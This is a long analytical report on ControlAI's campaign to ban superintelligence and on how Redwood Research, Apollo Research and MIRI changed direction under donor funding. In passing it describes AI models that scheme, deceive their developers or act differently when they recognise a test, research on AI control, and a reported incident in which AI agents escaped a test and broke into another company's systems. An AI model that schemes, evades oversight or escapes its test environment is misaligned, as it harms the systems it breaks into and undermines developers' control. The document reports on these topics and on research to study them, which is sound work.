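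Andrea Miotti, Conjecture's head of strategy and governance, worked on what governments should do about advanced AI. In October 2023 he, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Member governments would make the consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would do so in a highly secure laboratory that put safety first. Members would share the benefits, and companies could still build AI for narrow purposes. Miotti and his coauthors did not try to show that governments would agree to this.

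Miotti's later campaign still called for the prohibition but dropped the proposal for a laboratory. In 2026 Miotti wrote that it was unclear whether anyone should eventually try to build superintelligence under better institutions, and that a global ban would have to come first in any case.

He founded ControlAI to campaign for such policies. ControlAI began in October 2023, according to *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a funding plan by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour that it published in April 2026. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The British government was then about to hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Leahy, who had been invited, worked with ControlAI to press for a pause on AGI development and warned that the summit risked achieving very little.

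ControlAI's *About Us* names only Miotti as founder, though people sometimes credit Conjecture's founders. Leahy advised ControlAI before joining as its US director, and he now works from Washington. Alfour's formal position is unconfirmed, but he co-wrote the funding plan, and Amadori, who works at ControlAI, calls him a colleague. Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's incubator, is a policy researcher at ControlAI. ControlAI therefore came out of Conjecture's staff, and two of the company's three founders later took a large part in it. It is unconfirmed whether Conjecture also gave it money, office space or paid staff time in 2023.

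### Why donors pay for it

ControlAI has one legal body in Britain and another in the United States, and neither has shareholders. The British one is a private company limited by guarantee, whose members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it closes with debts. It is not a registered charity, and British law does not let a charity exist mainly to change the law. The American one is a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It can lobby for legislation without the limits that apply to ordinary charities, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income.

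Nobody could make a business out of a ban on superintelligence. A ban that worked would protect people whether or not they had paid towards it, so the organisation that won it would have no customers. An investor who held shares in other AI companies might even lose money from it.

The campaign would also have been less credible if it had been run from inside Conjecture. A ban would have restricted the company's strongest competitors, so a politician could reasonably have suspected Conjecture of lobbying for its own product.

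Few of ControlAI's donors are publicly known. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names one, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but does not give the amount. It is unconfirmed whether Open Philanthropy ever funded any of the work. Alfour has publicly attacked AI safety groups that avoid talking about extinction, and a critic read this as also attacking the philanthropists who support them. His attacks may have made a grant from an established funder less likely, but they are weak evidence that ControlAI never received one.

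ControlAI's budget is also unconfirmed. Amadori has said that the organization could grow about a hundredfold. Its most ambitious published budgets are $500 million to $1 billion a year, so his remark would imply spending of very roughly $5 million to $10 million in 2026. Conjecture may have cost a similar amount to run.

### The early campaigns and the dispute over candour

Between October 2023 and mid-2024, before it campaigned only on superintelligence, ControlAI ran three short campaigns, on the Bletchley summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people). Alfour later said it started with short campaigns to get its funding going. If that is right, the need for money affected ControlAI's choice of subjects in its first year, even though it had no investors.

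In its deepfakes campaign, ControlAI told the public that anyone could make a fake of a person from a single photograph or ten seconds of their voice, and that people used such fakes for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, thought the campaign exaggerated the problem and relied on cherry-picked statistics. He guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, mainly to slow AI down. Amadori quotes him as also writing that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had deliberately mixed up extinction risk with other issues to win political battles.

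Miotti replied with a dated list of public appearances, including Leahy's House of Lords speech in September 2023, a Cambridge Union debate that October, and, at the end, Miotti's own BBC interview in May 2026. He pointed out that ControlAI discusses extinction on its homepage and that more than 130 lawmakers had supported campaigns that mention it. He asked Habryka to give sources for anything else he thought they had done wrong.

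Amadori objected that Habryka made a sweeping accusation where most readers would see it, then defended much smaller ones when people challenged him. One of these was about a private call in 2023, when Alfour asked for moderation of two LessWrong comments he thought were unreasonably mean. Critics saw this as pressure to be coy about extinction. Amadori had not been on the call, but he thought one request mattered little compared with Alfour's years of public work on the subject.

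Miotti's list is a good answer to the charge that ControlAI's leaders hid their fear of extinction, but it does not establish why they campaigned on deepfakes. Miotti and colleagues say the campaign was sincere and still think deepfakes need legislation, but they also say they have since decided to work only on extinction risk. In early 2024, TIME ran an interview with Leahy headlined "Researcher: To Stop AI Killing Us, First Regulate Deepfakes". The interview supports Habryka's guess that slowing AI was one of the campaign's purposes. It also makes deception harder to allege, since Leahy discussed the connection in a national magazine.

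Someone who saw only the campaign page could still have missed that purpose. In June 2026, ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* criticised Anthropic for deliberately vague language in a blog post that news outlets had reported as a call for a global pause. By that standard, ControlAI's deepfakes page should have mentioned extinction if preventing it was a large part of the reason for the campaign.

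### How the briefings work

Since the end of 2024, ControlAI has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence. That December, its staff began contacting British parliamentarians they had never met. Miotti and colleagues compare their method to a sales funnel, in which a company tracks the share of people who move from each stage to the next and tries to increase it.

An adviser asks a lawmaker for a meeting, and there explains what superintelligence is, why many AI scientists fear it could kill everyone, and how an international agreement could prevent anyone from building it. According to Miotti and colleagues, most of the lawmakers had never heard this before, and few knew of the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety. The adviser ends by asking the lawmaker to publicly sign ControlAI's campaign statement.

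Once signatures were coming in steadily, ControlAI set a harder target. It began counting speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker referred to extinction from AI or to preventing superintelligence. A statement counts only if ControlAI briefed the lawmaker beforehand. By April 2026, the British total was 21. Speeches about job losses or autonomous weapons do not count, and Miotti and colleagues would consider it a failure if their staff spent time encouraging such speeches.

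Staff revise the briefing every week based on recent meetings and share it with colleagues in other countries. They can also show lawmakers in a new country a list of those who have already signed elsewhere, which ControlAI did not have when it started in Britain. Miotti expects each new adviser to do at least as well as the first ones did at the same stage, because the method does not depend on political connections or rare talent.

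Miotti and colleagues argue that clear numbers keep staff from fooling themselves about their progress, but numbers can also mislead if they rise without bringing the goal closer. The number of lawmakers who sign ControlAI's British statement is a good example. Signatories note that AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They do not ask for a ban, so a lawmaker could sign and still want companies to build superintelligence under strict rules.

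When a reader asked how ControlAI would notice that signatures had stopped being useful, Amadori answered that the group had changed its goals before and was already pursuing more ambitious ones. He has since reported that more than 70 British politicians were calling on the prime minister to lead an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. That number is a better measure of support for ControlAI's actual aim, and is little more than half the number of politicians who had backed its campaigns.

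### Results in Britain

By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed the original statement, according to a study by the pseudonymous forum user lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The supporters include the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith. About three staff members had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office.

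Of the politicians who were briefed and were not already supporters, nearly half signed. This rate is high, but it doesn't show how persuasive the briefing would be to Parliament as a whole, because politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation. Emails from the public were much less effective. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures.

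Two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction followed. Some peers went further than the statement. Before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead an international pause. He cited ControlAI among the organisations that had called for a prohibition. It is unconfirmed whether ControlAI had briefed him.

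On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, known as NC12, which would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or cause severe harm to human life. The minister would also have had to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. MPs can propose amendments whether or not the government is likely to accept them, and the Commons had not considered this one by early May. The government later rejected the general idea of an AI "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

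On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a complete bill, which ControlAI had also drafted. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti called it the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers any AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

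This definition avoids having to measure intelligence, but a regulator might be unable to confirm that a system had this ability until someone had built it, when it could be too late to enforce a ban. The bill would therefore also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that could help a developer build superintelligence. General-purpose AI needs many of the same inputs, so the bill's effect on it would depend largely on how broadly the government defined precursors.

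The bill had little chance of becoming law because private members' bills rarely pass without government support, and this one had none. Parliament scheduled its second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for 13 November. The outcome is unconfirmed.

The government was nevertheless taking the subject more seriously. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. He planned to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. The agreement he wanted, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, would require developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. People would also have to be able to step in when a system went wrong, but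 he did not propose a ban.

ControlAI may have helped bring this about, but it is hard to say how much. Burnham had just heard from the government's AI Security Institute that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic engineer had resigned with a public warning about extinction. Those events would have alarmed politicians whether or not ControlAI had briefed them.

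ControlAI also had far less access to ministers than AI companies did. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined. ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, who can ask for debates and propose bills but do not decide what the government supports.

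### Canada and the United States

In Canada, ControlAI tested whether one person could repeat the British work. Its only employee there had no previous policy experience, but had briefed 89 lawmakers by April 2026. The total reached about 100 the following month.

| Country | Staff working on lawmakers | Contacts by spring 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 3 | More than 160 meetings | 125 signatures, two Lords debates, one proposed amendment |
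| Canada | 1 | About 100 lawmakers | Several parliamentary hearings |
| United States | 1 to 2 | 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices | ControlAI shared a draft bill with both parties |

Leahy and Alfour testified to the Ethics Committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2025, while Leahy was still running Conjecture. Miotti appeared before the same committee in March 2026, and Leahy spoke to a Senate committee in April. Experts from other organisations also testified, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that had itself turned to advocacy. By then ControlAI had helped to bring the subject before a second national parliament, which is good evidence that the briefings work outside Britain, but it had not yet changed the law in either country.

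The American figures are harder to interpret because the sources disagree about how long the briefings took. Miotti and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that ControlAI had briefed the 18 members of Congress in five months, with about one employee for most of that time. The study with figures for early May gives the same number of members but a period of about nine months. The rate is nearly four members a month in the first account and about two in the second. At the slower rate, one adviser would need more than 20 years to meet all 535 members.

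Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which is probably what Miotti has called the first American bill to ban superintelligent AI. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause other AI development until the United States had safety regulations. It is unconfirmed whether they used ControlAI's draft, which Miotti says would let other AI development continue. He has promoted this difference as an advantage of ControlAI's version, especially for defence and economic competitiveness.

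A bill from a left-wing senator and a Democratic representative also tests ControlAI's expectation that the issue will stay nonpartisan. Miotti pointed to signs of concern on the right, including Vice President J.D. Vance's advice to AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But President Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Congress would need a large majority to enact a ban over his objection.

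### Comparing ControlAI with other British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures in sixteen months was a good result. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and recommended giving it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. They acknowledged this conflict of interest and published their assessment for criticism. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft.

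Seven of the campaigns, including ControlAI's, recruited members of Parliament or the devolved legislatures. Dividing each campaign's total by the time it took gives a rough comparison.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Average per month | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | Signed a statement on AI regulation |
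| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | Backed a referendum on the European Union |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | Signed open letters |
| Results UK | More than 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | Joined parliamentary groups |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | Endorsed broad principles |

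In the other two campaigns, Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months.

ControlAI did well for a group with three parliamentary staff, no existing contacts and an unfamiliar subject. Friends of the Earth gained supporters faster, but it had well over a hundred employees, celebrity support and a coalition of more than a hundred organisations. The People's Pledge campaigned on a question that most of the public already cared about. Monthly averages also make older organisations look slow, because they include the years after most of the likely supporters have joined.

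The ranking changes if one counts only MPs, who have more power than peers or members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI had signed up about 46 MPs after sixteen months, or 2.9 a month. Zero Hour recruited 192 over five and a half years, which is the same rate, and the People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. The study says ControlAI had signed up 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which it compares with the Palestine campaign's 6.8 per cent of councillors. But ControlAI's 125 signatories are 8.9 per cent of about 1,400, which is roughly the number of people in the two Westminster houses. The 125 include 32 members of devolved legislatures, who should not count towards that percentage. Without them it falls to about 6.6 per cent.

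The study also rates signing ControlAI's statement as a high level of commitment, the same rating it gives Zero Hour's request that politicians back a particular bill. This seems generous, because ControlAI was asking politicians to support binding regulation that the government had already promised. A Labour MP who signed was asking their own party to keep that promise.

Even a fair ranking would measure only how quickly ControlAI recruited supporters. The People's Pledge contributed to a referendum that took Britain out of the European Union, and Friends of the Earth helped win the world's first binding national climate law. ControlAI had no comparable success by May 2026. The study compares staff numbers but not spending, and does not examine other ways to reduce the risk from AI. Its claim that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective recipients of further funding therefore goes well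 beyond its evidence. One critic of ControlAI's earlier results wanted to see many of the politicians make AI takeover one of their main issues, which would be a better test than signatures.

### The $50 million plan

ControlAI published its own case for more money on 21 April 2026. Miotti and colleagues estimated that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10 per cent chance of securing an international ban within the next few years, and that $500 million would raise this to about 30 per cent. They called the $50 million figure very rough and said the required budget could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

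With $50 million, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and six to work with state legislators. It would repeat its British campaign in the other G7 countries and the European Union institutions. It would also spend about $16 million on advertising, which would buy 700 million to 5.3 billion views at typical YouTube prices of $3 to $23 per thousand. Miotti and colleagues assume that people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so ControlAI would probably concentrate its advertising on a small part of the population. A campaign with 800 million views could reach every American adult about three times, or a tenth of them about 30 times.

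The advertisements would ask people to write to their representatives. ControlAI had 180,000 email subscribers in April 2026 and hoped to have two million supporters within a year. About 2 per cent of subscribers act on a typical appeal, which would mean 40,000 people out of two million. If they all lived in the United States and were spread evenly, each member of the House of Representatives would hear from about 90 of them. ControlAI plans to concentrate on a few states, which would get it more attention.

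Miotti and colleagues think a modest budget could be enough because almost nobody wants to die, whereas campaigners on abortion or cannabis have to outspend opponents who want the opposite result. They describe $50 million as at most a tenth of what other major political campaigns cost, but by their own figures those campaigns cost only roughly four to eight times as much. They put spending at about $400 million on abortion, $185 million on cannabis legalisation and $220 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure.

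Miotti and Amadori's argument also has to account for people who expect to profit from superintelligence or do not believe it would be dangerous. Miotti noted that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had raised more than $125 million. He and Amadori did not expect ControlAI's funding to increase this opposition much, because they thought the companies would spend heavily anyway.

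One reader's more basic objection was a fear that politicians who learned how powerful AI could become would want to build it first, like Elon Musk, who had worried about extinction from AI before he helped to found OpenAI. Amadori replied that the job of Musk's co-founder Sam Altman, as an entrepreneur, was to start companies, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. The reader answered that a politician's job is to get power. Amadori's best argument is that every plan he has seen for a lasting ban needs widespread awareness of the danger. Even if that is true, it does not show that awareness would lead to a ban more often than to an arms race.

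Readers also questioned the 10 per cent figure. ControlAI had put it in the plan's title, but changed the title after a reader pointed to a footnote saying that the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. Two of the plan's authors had guessed separately, and both had arrived at about 10 and 30 per cent.

The footnote lists six conditions. ControlAI would have to keep a good internal culture while growing very quickly, its estimates about advertising would have to be right, and it would have to keep raising money if the work took more than a year. Superintelligence would have to become one of the ten most important political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. The governments leading the effort would have to understand the danger well enough to choose effective measures. The United States and China would have to join, or the other countries would need enough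 power to deter them.

For all six conditions to have a 10 per cent chance of being met, each would need a chance of about 68 per cent on average, assuming the earlier ones had been met. If the average were 50 per cent, the combined chance would be less than 2 per cent. An average of 68 per cent seems optimistic given the last condition alone, which requires two rival powers to give up a technology that each hopes will bring it economic and military advantages. A donor who thought extinction likely might still consider a 2 per cent chance worth $50 million a year.

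ControlAI was looking for a few donors of that kind. It invited individuals who could give at least $100,000 to get in touch, and it had no way to accept smaller gifts. One reader suggested raising money from hundreds of thousands of people paying $10 to $20 a month, which the reader said would also give ControlAI democratic legitimacy. At $15 a month, it would need almost 280,000 donors to raise $50 million a year, about 100,000 more than its number of email subscribers.

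## How organisations funded by Open Philanthropy changed course

Like Conjecture, other safety organisations gave up their first line of research. Redwood Research dropped interpretability in the same winter. Apollo Research started with an interpretability team, which later lost its leader, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned from research to public advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to all three. The comparison with Conjecture is imperfect because each also had other funding and Apollo eventually sold shares, but their histories show what groups did when they depended mainly on donors.

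### Redwood's year of interpretability

Redwood, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the closest match to Conjecture. It was about as old, grew about as fast and worked on the same subject in 2022. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series on organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, covered Redwood first and Conjecture second.

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million in four grants in 2021, $10.7 million in August 2022 to last 18 months, and $5.3 million in a later grant whose date is unconfirmed. All this money was for general support, so Redwood could change its research without submitting a new proposal. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. They could follow the research without waiting for papers, although critics worried that such close ties would make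 it hard for them to judge it impartially.

Redwood's leaders, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that the organisation began its first big project in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. They wanted to build a filter so reliable that a language model would never continue a story by describing an injury. Late that year they thought the project was going well and opened a second line of work, on interpretability. Anthropic's researchers had shown them promising unpublished results, and Shlegeris thought the subject suited his mathematical strengths. He now regrets giving that fit so much weight.

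Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months, and had about 20 people by mid-2022, counting interns. The filter fell well short of its goal, and Redwood's first account overstated the results. Several people complained, most helpfully Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Redwood published a correction with an apology. Shlegeris blames the mistake partly on pressure to look strong, because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff even though it was funded by grants.

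The interpretability researchers had some success. For example, they traced how a small language model identifies which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something. But they also developed causal scrubbing, a method for scoring such explanations, and the scores were discouraging.

Researchers explaining how a network does a task usually claim that some parts of it matter and the rest do not. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other text, then measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 4 when the researchers replace all the activations, and is 3.2 when they replace only the supposedly irrelevant ones. The explanation accounts for (4 − 3.2)/(4 − 2), or 40 per cent, of the model's performance. Shlegeris and Greenblatt applied the method to several explanations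 that researchers had previously given, and the scores were much lower than they had expected.

Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to explain how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this question because it accounted for a relatively large share of the models' errors, not because it looked easy. He found many small rules that added to and corrected one another. One, for instance, gave a word more weight if it began with a capital letter. He found no way to write the rules down that reproduced the model's behaviour, short of training another model. He never published most of this work. The work is useful evidence because interpretability researchers often choose behaviour they expect to be able to explain, which makes their methods look better than they are. But the models were tiny, and Greenblatt warns that the results may not fully carry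 over to large ones.

Shlegeris remembers making up his mind about interpretability in about December 2022, during a week's break in a training course that Redwood was running on it. He asked himself whether the subject deserved so much effort, and then he and Greenblatt listed the safety problems that people could solve only by looking inside a model. For most of these problems, the best first project did not require an explanation that humans could understand. Both now think Redwood should probably never have worked on interpretability.

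The reasons Shlegeris and Greenblatt give for Redwood's change of course are all about the research, and Redwood still had most of an 18-month grant to spend. Money could have played some part, though, because the FTX Future Fund had promised Redwood $6.6 million and FTX went bankrupt only a month before Shlegeris's week in the classroom.

Over the next year Redwood shrank to four full-time staff. Some left because they wanted to continue with interpretability, and Shlegeris encouraged others to go. During the first half of 2023, those who remained looked for problems on which methods that use a model's internals would beat simpler ones, but the simpler methods kept working better. Then, in the last 20 minutes of a meeting, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked what they would do if they had to align powerful AI immediately. Greenblatt spent months on the question, and it led to Redwood's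 new subject, AI control, which means limiting the harm AI models can do even if they are working against their developers. (Conjecture used "control" in a different sense.) A grantmaker therefore helped to start Redwood's new direction, but her question does not seem to have been a condition of a grant.

After finishing their first paper on the subject, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, where they thought they could put the ideas into practice. For a while they were the only full-time staff left. A nonprofit can shrink like this if its funder still thinks the work is good. Redwood later grew back to 12 full-time employees.

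### Apollo's interpretability team and its change of legal form

Apollo Research, which opened in London in 2023 with Marius Hobbhahn as chief executive, took people and ideas directly from Conjecture. Its launch announcement listed eight founding members, including the three people who wrote Conjecture's sparse autoencoder post. Of the three, Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, Dan Braun led engineering, and Beren Millidge had already left for another job.

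Apollo wanted to detect deception, where a model seems to share its developers' aims but does not. Part of the team designed behavioural tests. The rest worked on interpretability, including the problem of superposition, because Apollo expected that capable models would eventually fool any purely behavioural test. It thought interpretability was not yet ready for the most advanced models, and said it would scale up its experiments quickly so that it could drop them early if they failed.

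At launch, Apollo had some starter funding but needed another $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, slightly more than the gap, for a new organisation "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive". A second grant, of $2,178,700 for general support, is dated May 2024 in *Apollo Research* by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give the money. Open Philanthropy now listed capability evaluations first among Apollo's areas of work and interpretability second, which may reflect changes already under way at Apollo.

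The two grants, worth $3.7 million together, did not make Apollo financially secure. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that Apollo had kept an average runway of nine months since the middle of the year. At about the same time, Conjecture, which relied on investors, had enough cash for roughly seven months. Apollo also earned money from governments and AI companies, but it was still looking for donors who would each commit at least $1 million a year. Fundraising took so much of its leaders' time that their technical work and management suffered.

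Apollo's interpretability team had come to doubt sparse autoencoders and was working on a replacement that would divide up a network's parameters instead of its activations. The method would look for the smallest set of simple subnetworks that together do what the whole network does. The team had so far tested it only on toy models. Apollo also hoped to become the main centre for interpretability outside the large AI companies, and was looking for a big funder to pay for this.

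One donor had already asked Apollo to design a programme to support the whole field. To prepare it, Sharkey organised a review of unsolved problems, working with researchers from other groups. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published the review in January 2025 as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Six of them gave Apollo as their affiliation.

Sharkey has since left Apollo and, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, an interpretability company, where his team works on splitting up parameters. Apollo's announcements in 2026 concentrate on monitoring AI agents and on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. When and why Apollo's interpretability team stopped work is unconfirmed. The large funder may never have appeared, or Goodfire may have offered the researchers more. Goodfire has raised $150 million,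 about 40 times what Open Philanthropy is known to have given Apollo, in a single round that valued it at $1.25 billion. This line of research began at Conjecture with investors' money, moved to Apollo with donors' money, and now continues at Goodfire with investors' money.

Apollo soon turned to investors too. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits (Apollo Research, 2026). Its main reasons were that demand for its research and testing was growing faster than it thought a nonprofit could serve, and that safety work in general needed to be much bigger. A separate team would build products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents while they write code.

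Apollo had warned in 2023 that it might become a company. It said it would ideally be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money, and that the decision would depend on how much of that money it could get and whether it found a product that made AI safer, such as interpretability tools. Its leaders also told foundations throughout that they might change its legal form. Given those conditions, the change suggests that donations had not kept up with Apollo's plans, though in its 2026 announcement Apollo mentioned demand and scale, not a shortage of donations.

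Under its new structure, Apollo planned to keep product staff apart from researchers, as Conjecture had in 2022. Conjecture's founders had asked people to trust them, but Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, a second seat will go to another mission director. In either case mission directors would hold a third of the votes, so the other directors could outvote them.

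The venture firm 50Y led Apollo Research's first round of investment, whose size is unconfirmed. Juniper Ventures, another investor, also backed Goodfire. Apollo paid the old nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, and the nonprofit was to spend what it had left on its original purposes. Donors still pay for some of the research and governance work. Apollo has continued to argue for stricter outside scrutiny of AI companies since selling shares, and in September 2026 it called for independent evaluators with the same access as employees.

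### MIRI's reserves and its turn to advocacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000. For many years its researchers studied mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. They hoped the answers would help people design AI whose aims they could trust.

Open Philanthropy was slow to support MIRI's research. It gave $500,000 in 2016 while expressing strong reservations about the work. In 2017, after an outside machine learning expert praised one of MIRI's results, it committed $3.75 million over three years. It then made two-year grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020. The four grants totalled about $14.6 million.

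In 2017 MIRI also began a new research programme, most of which it kept secret. In December 2020 its leaders announced that the programme had largely failed and that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI that same year, so the money did not keep MIRI's leaders from admitting failure.

They then had no comparable project for about three years. MIRI could afford this because of two cryptocurrency donations in 2021. An anonymous donor gave about $15.6 million, to be spent in yearly portions until 2025, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. MIRI held no public fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2025, when it set out to raise $6 million. Its leaders had far longer to decide what to do next than Conjecture's founders did.

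MIRI announced in January 2024 that it was turning to advocacy. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI would therefore focus on persuading governments to stop the development of more powerful AI through an international agreement, and give research lower priority. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

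A shortage of money does not explain this decision, since MIRI had plenty. But MIRI was then funded mostly by donors other than Open Philanthropy, so its history does not show that a group dependent on Open Philanthropy could have made the same change. Whether MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to pay for the advocacy is unconfirmed.

### The four organisations side by side

| | Conjecture | Redwood | Apollo | MIRI |
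|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main money | Investors, probably about $25 million by the end of 2023 | Open Philanthropy, $25.4 million in general support | Open Philanthropy, $3.7 million; other donors and contracts; investors from 2026 | Open Philanthropy, about $14.6 million by 2020; about $20 million in cryptocurrency in 2021 |
| Length of commitment | No promise beyond each investment | 18 months for the largest grant | Unconfirmed; about nine months' runway in 2024 | Two or three years for most grants; about five for the largest donation |
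| Who could stop the work | The founders; investors by refusing more money | Its leaders and board; the funder by not renewing | Its leaders and board; funders by not renewing | Its leaders and board; no single funder after 2021 |
| Dates of change | November 2022, 2025, March 2026 | December 2022 | After January 2025 (interpretability); January 2026 (legal form) | December 2020, January 2024 |
| Stated reason | Little progress on alignment; later, by a second-hand account, funding and competition | Explanations scored poorly and easier methods existed | Unconfirmed for interpretability; demand and scale for the legal form | Research would not succeed in time |
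| New direction | Cognitive emulation, then another product, then closure | AI control | Scheming, evaluations and monitoring products | Campaigning for an international halt |

Redwood and Conjecture reached their conclusions about interpretability within about a month of each other. Both judged the research by what it let people do that they could not do before. Staff at Google DeepMind, who depended on neither donors nor venture investors, became disappointed later. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains their change of course, gives the example of stopping a model from acting differently when it recognises a test. The best method was to add a single direction to the model's activations, calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts, even though researchers had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders.

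The organisations differed more in what they did next. Redwood lost most of its staff and tried several small projects before it settled on a new subject, and MIRI waited for years. Conjecture announced its new agenda within about three months and still had more than 20 employees in mid-2023.

Most of the stated reasons come from leaders explaining their own decisions, sometimes years later. Redwood's account is the most convincing because Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe many of their own mistakes and had little to gain by doing so. Conjecture and Apollo were looking for customers when they gave their reasons.

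### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy supported interpretability throughout this period. In 2021 it invited proposals in four areas of alignment research, including interpretability. It made its first grant to Apollo about six months after Redwood and Conjecture had both lost faith in interpretability. It also gave smaller sums, such as $737,000 over two years to a group under Atticus Geiger for interpretability research, free course materials and a mentoring programme.

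In February 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals again, expecting to spend about $40 million, and listed 21 areas of technical safety research. Several involved looking inside models, such as monitoring their activations or building benchmarks for interpretability tools. Others concerned deceptive behaviour, resistance to attack and the kind of work Redwood had taken up. Good Ventures later recorded $1.1 million in funding to Redwood for collaborations with outside researchers on related projects.

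A grantee that only wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have had good reason to stay in interpretability in 2022. Redwood moved away from interpretability, and Open Philanthropy very probably kept funding Redwood. It almost certainly made the $5.3 million grant after Redwood's change of mind, because the previous grant was meant to last until early 2024.

Conjecture may have felt the preference more strongly because it had no such grant. It had tried to make its work easier for established funders to follow, and those funders had publicly asked for interpretability. Its leaders did not say which parts of the work they had adapted.

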